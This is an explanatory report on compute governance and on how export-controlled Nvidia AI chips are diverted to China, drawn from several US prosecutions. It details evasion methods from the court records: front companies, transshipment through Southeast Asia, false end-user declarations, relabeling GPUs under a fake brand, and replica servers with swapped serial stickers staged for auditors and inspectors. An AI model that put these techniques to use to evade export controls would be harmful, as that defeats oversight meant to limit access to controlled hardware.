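# Counterfeit, relabeled and smuggled AI chips as a weak point in compute governance

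## Why diverted AI chips matter, and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI accelerator (AI chip) is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a kind of chip first made for video games, and most come from the US company Nvidia. Governments care who buys them because training a leading model takes a great many. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the more powerful chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

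Some chips still reach excluded buyers. Diversion means sending a genuine chip to a place, user or use that its export terms do not allow. Smuggling is diversion by concealment. Smugglers often use a front company, which buys in its own name and hides the real customer, or transshipment, which means moving goods through a third country on the way to their real destination.

### From Nvidia to the final operator

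Few customers buy a bare accelerator. Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, and they must constantly exchange intermediate results. Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that connections of 400 gigabits per second or more are standard in modern data centers. The chips also need host processors, power supplies and heavy cooling. Most AI chips reach the market inside a server, a computer that supplies all of this and usually holds eight or more accelerators. The item that crosses a border is therefore usually a server, and the name on its case is often not Nvidia's.

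Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three ways customers buy them: directly from Nvidia; from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE; or through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to a great many resellers, mostly small and scattered around the world.

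A chip on the longest of these routes changes hands four times before anyone switches it on, and Nvidia deals with only the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail, partly because the trail runs through several jurisdictions and partly because sellers are responsible for a reseller's conduct only if they had "knowledge" of the diversion. BIS holds the quantities and end users (the parties who will ultimately operate the chips) that exporters declare in licence applications and export filings. It can use these records to total shipments over time, but not to determine which chips are in a given building today.

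### Chips as a point of control

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing power, or "compute". In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) summarizes earlier writers' case for it, which rests on three properties of compute. Compute is detectable, because training runs need buildings full of equipment that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can deny someone the chips. It is also quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model is a rough measure of what the model can do. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control, because anyone with a copy can make another.

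The supply chain is also narrow. A handful of companies design the leading accelerators, TSMC makes most of them, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. Rules that bind these few companies therefore cover nearly the whole world supply, at least at the start of the chain.

Several laws already impose duties based on training compute. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who train with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has built an independent technical means of checking them.

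Diversion weakens this scheme in several ways. Most obviously, the buyer whom the licence was meant to exclude gets the chips. Diversion also distorts estimates of national computing power based on sales records. If a trading company in one country declares a thousand servers as its own and ships them to another, the estimate will be too high for the first country and too low for the second. Reporting duties fail as well, because a developer with illegally obtained chips has an obvious reason not to report what it trains on them, and the regulator does not know whom to ask. Detection is less affected, since a very large data center is hard to hide from satellites and power-grid data. But power readings do not identify the owner of the chips, and on their own they cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.

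According to Ansari's analysis, export controls rely on someone being able to verify the end user and end use after the sale and to notice diversion through third countries. The controls themselves provide no way to do either. How much this matters depends on how many chips are diverted, which outsiders can only estimate.

### US export rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer projects. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised and extended it a year later. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself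 was located. In December 2024, BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have set up a tiered licensing system for the entire world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement to a different part of the regulations, so exporters asked BIS whether the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May 2026.

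Meanwhile the policy on China had loosened. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. It now decides case by case for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it works on.

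The rule also attaches conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its US customers have received.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay US orders.
- An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment on US soil.
- The recipient must screen its own customers, so that barred parties do not get remote access.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to enter the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they do. Chips sent on to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

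As of early December 2026 that policy is still in force, but few chips are being shipped under it. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason. On 19 November a new BIS rule took effect. It formally rescinded most of the January 2025 rule, extended licensing to large-scale remote access, and added licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

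Congress may go further. Its leaders plan to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. One of the three, which is not yet law, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

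### Doubts about controlling chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese firm that US rules barred from buying Nvidia's best processors could lawfully rent time on them in a data center abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If so, stopping chips at the border achieved less than it seemed to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Renting also differs from diversion because a rented chip stays in a known building, with an operator who keeps billing records and can cut the customer off. A government can close the rental gap by changing the law, but diversion is already illegal, so another prohibition does nothing unless someone can find the chips.

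Legal sales raise a harder problem. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show BIS approving more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Next to that number, a smuggling ring with a few thousand chips looks minor. The records carry the note "Approved, not shipped", however, and Beijing has been restricting imports in order to reduce China's dependence on US technology. Reuters reported, in AsiaOne's summary, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. (That figure is hard to square with Nvidia's accounts. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so either most of the sales fell outside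 that quarter or the stockpile is smaller than reported.)

For licensed chips, unlike smuggled ones, the government also has a named recipient, a test report and a quantity. Chips above the performance ceiling cannot be licensed. The doubt is therefore reasonable for the H200 and weaker chips, where diversion adds little to what an approved Chinese company could get by applying for a licence. It is much weaker for Blackwell chips, which are above the ceiling, and for buyers such as military suppliers, who would not get a licence for any chip.

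Chinese-made accelerators could make diverted chips irrelevant. When the first licensed H200s arrived in August 2026, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that they had come too late because domestic chips had already captured the market. But Chinese demand for Nvidia's hardware persists. Reuters found that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s within a few months, and Beijing's policy, rather than a lack of willing buyers, held imports down. The doubt is more serious over the long term. Ansari argues that hardware-based governance is practicable only while chipmaking stays concentrated, and that this window is narrowing. The more ambitious mechanisms, such as on-chip meters that count operations, could arrive too late, since they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more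 years to spread widely.

The last doubt is whether regulators can detect large training runs. Rahman calculates that newer training methods would let a well-funded developer spread a large run over many sites, each too small to attract notice, at a considerable loss of efficiency. Rahman does not conclude that compute governance is hopeless, and recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and registration thresholds that account for memory as well as speed. If anything, the difficulty of detection makes diversion matter more, because regulators who can't spot the sites have to rely on knowing who bought the chips, and diversion makes that knowledge unreliable.

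### Counterfeiting, relabeling, diversion and grey-market resale

News reports tend to run these four together under "smuggled" or "fake" chips. They differ in what is false.

| Term | What is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting | The item itself: its make, grade, age or origin | A dealer sells a worn, lower-grade card as a new top model |
| Relabeling | The name, brand, serial number or description of a genuine item | A genuine Nvidia GPU travels under another company's brand |
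| Diversion | The destination, user or use | A company declares genuine servers for its own offices and sends them to an excluded buyer |
| Grey-market resale | Only the sales channel, which the maker did not authorize | A shop with no agreement with Nvidia sells surplus genuine cards to a permitted local customer |

Grey-market resale does not necessarily break any export rule, but it takes chips out of the channels in which the maker knows its customers, which makes later diversion harder to trace. Relabeling is usually a means to diversion.

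One case can involve several of these at once. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, the indictment alleges that servers had already gone to China illegally when inspectors came to look for them, and that non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in their place. If this is true, the servers were genuine but diverted, and the replicas were fakes meant to deceive inspectors rather than buyers, which puts them slightly outside the usual meaning of "counterfeit".

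Counterfeiting is also more likely to be reported than diversion. The buyer of a counterfeit has been cheated, and will often find out when the card fails or runs slowly. Someone who buys a diverted chip gets what they paid for, so neither buyer nor seller has a reason to report the sale, and someone outside the deal has to discover it. Testing the chip won't reveal the diversion, because a diverted accelerator is genuine and works as it should.

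## Relabeled GPUs and sham buyers in four US prosecutions

In four US criminal cases, prosecutors allege that buyers lied about who would receive Nvidia hardware, or where, to get it to China. Three of the cases are in Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles, and the fourth concerns an order that was meant to go through Thailand. In the Houston case, a businessman and his company have pleaded guilty. Most of the prosecutors' claims about everyone else are still allegations.

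The reliability of a fact depends partly on the kind of court document it comes from. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement that there are grounds for an arrest, and an indictment is a formal charge by a grand jury. Both give only the prosecution's side. A plea agreement is better evidence, at least about the defendant's own conduct, because in it the defendant admits the facts, usually hoping for a lighter sentence.

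### Hao Global's purchases in Houston

Operation Gatekeeper is a smuggling investigation led from Houston. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from nearby Missouri City, and his company Hao Global LLC pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

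Hao Global, the sham buyer, "had virtually no assets or resources", U.S. Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said at a news conference (KEDT, 2025). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. Some of the money came through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

The Wire China, working from the plea agreement and other court papers, identifies the seller as the server maker Lenovo. Hsu's first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs in an AI server, so this was probably 480 chips at about $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took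 them to New York, and flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore.

Lenovo saw this as a domestic sale, which needs no export licence, so no licensing officer at BIS had a reason to look at it. Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme, and the company says Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Still, a firm with virtually no assets was ordering millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked in the same article whether Lenovo should have done better due diligence.

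The second order was larger. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, but BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta in February. CyberScoop reports that the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information".

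### The SANDKYAN labels

The purchases continued after Atlanta, now through warehouses around New York City. Prosecutors have charged two more men over what happened there and afterwards. Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country, based on a sworn statement by a BIS agent (O'Neill, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). Benlin Yuan, who heads the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, is charged with conspiring to violate the export-control law, based on a sworn statement by another agent (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). Both have pleaded not guilty.

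O'Neill describes a pickup from the seller's distribution center on 14 March, about a month after the stop in Atlanta. He does not name Hao Global or Lenovo, or say whether anyone had told the seller about the detained shipment. The chips arrived the next day at a New York warehouse run by a US logistics company, which later leased a second warehouse in New Jersey.

According to O'Neill, Gong hired "engineers" who came to the warehouses supposedly to test and inspect the goods, but who replaced or covered Nvidia's labels with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand of which agents could find no trace. From 12 March until at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company filed export declarations in which it described similar shipments as "adapters", stated that no licence was required and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport.

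The exporter named in the filings was a Colorado company. Agents who went to its address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and they could find no valid bank account or business activity for the company. One visit was enough to show that the exporter was probably a front, but the declarations had already been going through for two months.

O'Neill writes that agents "received information" on 10 May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in the New Jersey warehouse, but he does not say from whom. On the same day a representative of the logistics company told agents that 14 pallets were in storage and 26 more were on the way. The representative had watched the "engineers" at work at least once and had seen that the goods were marked Nvidia, although the customer's orders gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets. Two days later an undercover agent visited and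 asked one of the workers, in Mandarin, why they were changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes". BIS took the goods away on 13 May.

Some of the pallets apparently had nothing to do with Hsu. Shipping papers listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller of some goods, and an invoice showed an Australian company buying 100 H200s for delivery to Australia. If O'Neill is right about what the warehouse was for, it served several supply lines, and stopping Hao Global alone would not have closed the warehouse.

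### A $1 million payment to get the chips back

The people waiting for the chips did not know that the government had them. Fox alleges that they believed the undercover agent was a thief, and that one of them offered him $1 million for the chips, provided someone inspected them first. Yuan allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for his company, and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention where the chips were going.

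On 27 May the inspectors opened each box while agents watched. Their instructions included photographs of Nvidia labels and of Nvidia boards with SANDKYAN labels on them, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the goods were adapters. The $1 million then arrived in a bank account the government had set up. When three trucks came the next morning, BIS agents openly detained the shipment. Fox also alleges that Yuan discussed lying to BIS about who the customer was, and that his company stored a separate batch of Nvidia GPUs that later left the country.

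Fox's inventory of the detained goods lists 91 H200 baseboards, 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Super Micro servers, 14 boxes of H200 units and 23 other Nvidia baseboards, together worth about $30.3 million. The agents had those last 23 boards in their own storage and knew Nvidia had made them, but could not tell which model they were because someone had altered the labels. A customs officer checking an ordinary shipment with consistent papers would have had much less information.

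### How much of the $160 million got out

The Justice Department's figure of $160 million includes attempted exports. According to The Wire China, it is roughly what Hsu initially agreed to pay for more than 7,000 GPUs. The two orders with known prices total $66.4 million and 2,880 chips, and O'Neill puts the purchases from the same seller at "at least $60 million". These totals include chips that didn't reach China, namely the 32 boards that agents stopped in Atlanta and whatever part of the New Jersey haul was Hsu's. The purchase records and roughly $50 million in wires from China suggest that well under half of the $160 million in GPUs arrived, although CyberScoop describes all of it as sold to Chinese businesses.

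Even 7,000 chips would be few for a leading developer, since training a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that such quantities may instead go to research institutions or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users, saying that China has more than enough domestic chips for that purpose. The court papers trace some of the chips to Fortune Global and to a Shenzhen equipment supplier connected with it, but neither is clearly the end user.

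### Guilty pleas, a delayed trial and a disputed ruling

Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison for smuggling and five for the export violations. He has agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but the outcome is unclear. Courts often postpone a cooperating defendant's sentencing until after the trial of the people he might testify against, and in June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt delayed the trial of Gong and Yuan.

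EconoTimes' round-up *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (1 December 2026) mentions "judgments" and "one decision excluding key evidence" among five chip cases. It does not name the case, court or date for either, and it reports no sentence for Hsu. Without a court order to support it, the claim about excluded evidence is best treated as unconfirmed.

The evidence dispute in Houston was over White House records. On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Judge Hoyt later ordered the Justice Department to give the defense internal White House material about that decision. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* explains that this in effect treated the president as part of the prosecution team. Hoyt withdrew the order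 on 15 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Both rulings were about discovery, meaning what prosecutors must show the defense before trial, and neither kept any evidence from a jury.

The change of policy may still matter at the trial. Every chip model named in the Houston papers is an H200 or something weaker, so the looser policy of January 2026 would cover it, and jurors may wonder how dangerous it can be to export a chip that the government has since approved for sale. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export-control cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might need a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that Trump's remarks had not changed the policy at the time. The prosecutors' legal position still looks sound, because the shipments took place months before the new policy,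 nobody had a licence, and an exporter still needs one.

### A real-estate company in Tampa

The Tampa case also involves a sham buyer, but the supplier is among the accused. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, LLC, a Tampa company that never took part in a real-estate transaction. Prosecutors allege that from September 2023 to November 2025 Ho, Li, Jing Chen and Brian Raymond conspired to buy Nvidia GPUs in Janford's name and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Fox 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the recipients in those two countries were also front groups.

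The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supercomputers containing H100s and the other 50 H200s. The government wants to keep the H200s. The Justice Department gives no total value for the goods, only the $3.89 million that the defendants allegedly received by wire from China. At the roughly $23,000 a chip that Hsu agreed to pay in his second order, the 50 H200s alone would be worth more than $1 million.

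Prosecutors say that Raymond's electronics company in Alabama sold the ten supercomputers and that Raymond knew where the chips were going, so he had no reason to question why a real-estate company wanted them. Fortune (2025) reports that the indictment describes him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. If that is true, the chips stayed within authorized sales channels until they were sold to Janford, and the person responsible for asking about the end user was part of the scheme. Nvidia and HPE might have caught it only by checking their distributor's customers.

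Officers arrested all four defendants in November 2025 on charges that include conspiracy, export violations, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Each export violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department credits three investigating agencies but does not say what first alerted them. EconoTimes reports guilty pleas in its round-up of five cases but does not attribute any to the Tampa defendants.

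### Servers declared for Singapore and Malaysia

In the newest of the four cases, officers arrested the owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The three-count indictment charges him with smuggling more than $300 million worth of export-controlled servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork to route the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, Uko (2026) reports in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, names the defendant as Greg Lui and his company as Earthmade Computer, and writes that $176 million moved by wire. No court has tested these allegations.

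According to EconoTimes, the paperwork appeared valid when the servers left the United States, and prosecutors say that neither destination required a licence at the time. So the exporter did not have to apply to BIS before shipping, and no licensing officer had to decide whether the stated customer was plausible. An inspection in Los Angeles could have shown whether a crate held what the papers described, but not where it would go after Kuala Lumpur.

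Under a November 2026 BIS rule, advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The list includes all the Southeast Asian transit countries in these four cases. A licence application gives BIS a chance to question the end user before the goods leave, a chance it did not have in Los Angeles. The licence requirement would not have helped with Hsu's first purchase, because the seller believed the chips were staying in the United States.

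### The order for 750 servers that never shipped

In the fourth case, prosecutors allege an attempt to order 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and send them to China through Thailand. Nvidia and Super Micro reported the order, and none of the servers shipped. At about $227,000 each, the servers could well have been eight-GPU machines, since Hsu paid $180,000 for an H100 baseboard alone. The order would then have included about 6,000 accelerators, close to the 7,000 that Hsu set out to buy and far more than the Tampa defendants allegedly handled.

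| Case | Goods | Route or declared destination | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | First the US, then Thailand, later Canada | Agents in Atlanta and New Jersey, after the first order had reached Hong Kong |
| Tampa | 400 A100s, ten HPE supercomputers, 50 H200s | Malaysia and Thailand | Law enforcement, after the A100s had allegedly reached China |
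| Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | Singapore and Malaysia | No reported stop before the arrest |
| Thailand order | 750 servers, about $170 million | Thailand | Nvidia and Super Micro, before shipment |

(Totals across such cases need care. Dennis arrives at $974 million for Houston, Tampa, Los Angeles and the separate Super Micro indictment, but that sum adds together goods that arrived, goods that agents stopped and, for Tampa, money received by wire.)

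The declared destination does not explain why the 750-server order failed, because Hsu also named a Thai end user for his $55.6 million order, and Lenovo released the first boards. Size may have played a part, since a single $170 million order invites questions. But $55.6 million was also an enormous sum for a company like Hao Global, and that did not stop the sale.

The sellers' conduct explains more. In Tampa the supplier was allegedly one of the conspirators, and in Los Angeles the accused man owned the exporting company. Lenovo asked Hsu who the end user was and accepted a false answer. By contrast, the chip designer and the server builder both seem to have been close enough to the order for 750 servers to see it, and they reported it while they still had the goods. In the other three cases, as far as the public record shows, no seller reported the deal. An export check and then a tip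 exposed the Houston scheme. Grunewald says the tipster acted "out of the goodness of their heart", and he favors letting BIS pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties.

Four prosecutions are weak evidence for a general rule, and they are not a random sample, because undetected schemes leave no court records. A company that reports one bad order may miss another. Super Micro helped stop this order, but the three men charged in the replica-server case, including a company co-founder, allegedly diverted Super Micro's own servers. The company is not a defendant in that case. Blocking a shipment does not necessarily end a scheme either. About a month after BIS detained his boards in Atlanta, Hsu was collecting more chips from the same seller.

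## Replica servers and swapped labels in the Super Micro and Megaspeed case

Lenovo relied on little more than the buyer's word and paperwork when it sold to Hao Global. In a much larger case in New York, there were also checks on the servers after the sale. Super Micro sent auditors to a customer's warehouse in August 2025, and the Commerce Department sent inspectors in December. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China, and that the defendants and their associates put non-working replicas in their place for both visits.

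The case, *United States v. Liaw*, is before Judge Edgardo Ramos in the federal court in Manhattan. One man has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and two are fugitives. No jury has heard the evidence yet.

### Company-1 and its $2.5 billion of servers

In March 2026 the court unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder of Super Micro, a board member and its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer".

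The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged each man with three counts of conspiracy, according to its release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Conspiring to violate the export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, while conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. To prove conspiracy, prosecutors must show an agreement to break the law, but they don't have to trace every server to its final address. Defrauding the United States can include deceiving an agency to obstruct its work, so what the Commerce inspectors saw in the warehouse is directly relevant to that count.

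On paper, the customer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had buyers in China, and directed Company-1's executives to place the orders. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False documents presented Company-1 as the end user, and neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send the servers to China.

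If the charges are true, Company-1 had a member of the seller's board working on its behalf, whereas Hsu had to get past Lenovo's compliance staff from the outside.

The figure of $2.5 billion needs some care. It is roughly what Company-1 paid for servers in 2024 and 2025. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, among others, treats the whole amount as diverted to China. The prosecutors give a firm figure for what went there only for a few weeks in the spring of 2025: at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May. (FDD (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, has $150 million for April and May, which looks like a slip.)

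Neither figure comes with a chip count. The order for 750 servers that never shipped implies a price of about $227,000 a server. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers with 18,000 accelerators, and the full $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers with 88,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because some of the servers may have held B200s, which cost more. Even so, the servers moved in those few weeks probably held more chips than the 7,000 or so that Hsu set out to buy altogether.

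The Washington Times (2026) suggested that the looser policy on chip sales to China could make the case hard to prosecute. As in Houston, that argument applies to the H100s and H200s in the indictment, but not to the B200, a Blackwell chip above the ceiling for licensed sales.

### Holds, leases and a count of 2,107

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on its shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and of arranging for a "friendly" auditor. They say he helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-center space for the servers it was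 buying.

A company that pays hundreds of millions of dollars for AI servers normally wants to run them, which takes a lot of electricity, because they lose value quickly. An eight-GPU H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. Two thousand of them would need around 20 megawatts before cooling, and everything that Company-1 bought might need about 100 megawatts. A lease is easy to fake, but an auditor could have asked the utility, which has no stake in the sale, whether a power supply on that scale existed.

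In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at replicas, and that the defendants had staged thousands of them where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York published photographs of some of the replicas in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. According to EconoTimes, the indictment also describes one auditor as away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

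The count of 2,107 servers is odd even at face value. If those were all Company-1 had bought for $2.5 billion, each would have cost about $1.2 million, some five times the price in the order for 750. At the price in that order, they would have been worth about $480 million. So even if all 2,107 were genuine, most of the purchases would have been unexplained, unless the auditors had come to check only some of the orders or Company-1 had bought much of its stock after August. (The $480 million is close to the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China that spring, which may be a coincidence.) Comparing the count with Super Micro's own sales records would have cost nothing, and this check works even when every machine in the warehouse looks genuine.

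### The eve of the Commerce inspection

The Commerce Department visited in December 2025 for an end-use check, which is meant to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right party. By then, some of the replicas from August were back in a Company-1 warehouse. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. The two allegedly unboxed replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the replicas in Super Micro's boxes.

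EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection, and adds that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Asia Times places the warehouse in Thailand and dates the footage to August 2025. December is more likely, because two other summaries of the indictment connect the hair dryer with the Commerce visit. The same replicas were used for both inspections, which may explain the confusion.

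The replicas had already passed for Super Micro servers in August. The most likely reason for changing their stickers is that the Commerce inspectors were coming to look for particular serial numbers, which differed from those on the August labels. If so, a single replica stood in for two different servers within four months. Neither the auditors nor the inspectors could have noticed this on their own, but comparing photographs from the two visits might have revealed it.

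It is unclear whether the inspectors believed what they saw. Prosecutors call the staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December 2026 that the Justice Department had been investigating the case with the Commerce Department and the FBI for more than a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The investigation therefore began at least ten days before the recording, so the inspectors may have been suspicious when they arrived. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun three months after the visit.

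The episode is therefore weaker evidence against government inspections than it first appears. The visit may have helped the prosecution by prompting Sun and his associate to use a hair dryer in view of a camera. But it came at least seven months after $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China, so it could not have recovered them.

### A guilty plea and a fourth defendant

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November, which may be the date of a later filing. Sun admitted four counts, including the three conspiracies, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026)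 identifies the fourth as obstruction of justice. Prosecutors had not charged Sun with obstruction in March, but the count would fit what they say he did before and during the Commerce inspection.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Sun's agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, so he is likely to be a witness against Liaw. Liaw's lawyers can point out that Sun hopes for a lighter sentence. Sun is under home detention in New York, and two of his accounts at a Taiwanese bank are frozen. He is to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

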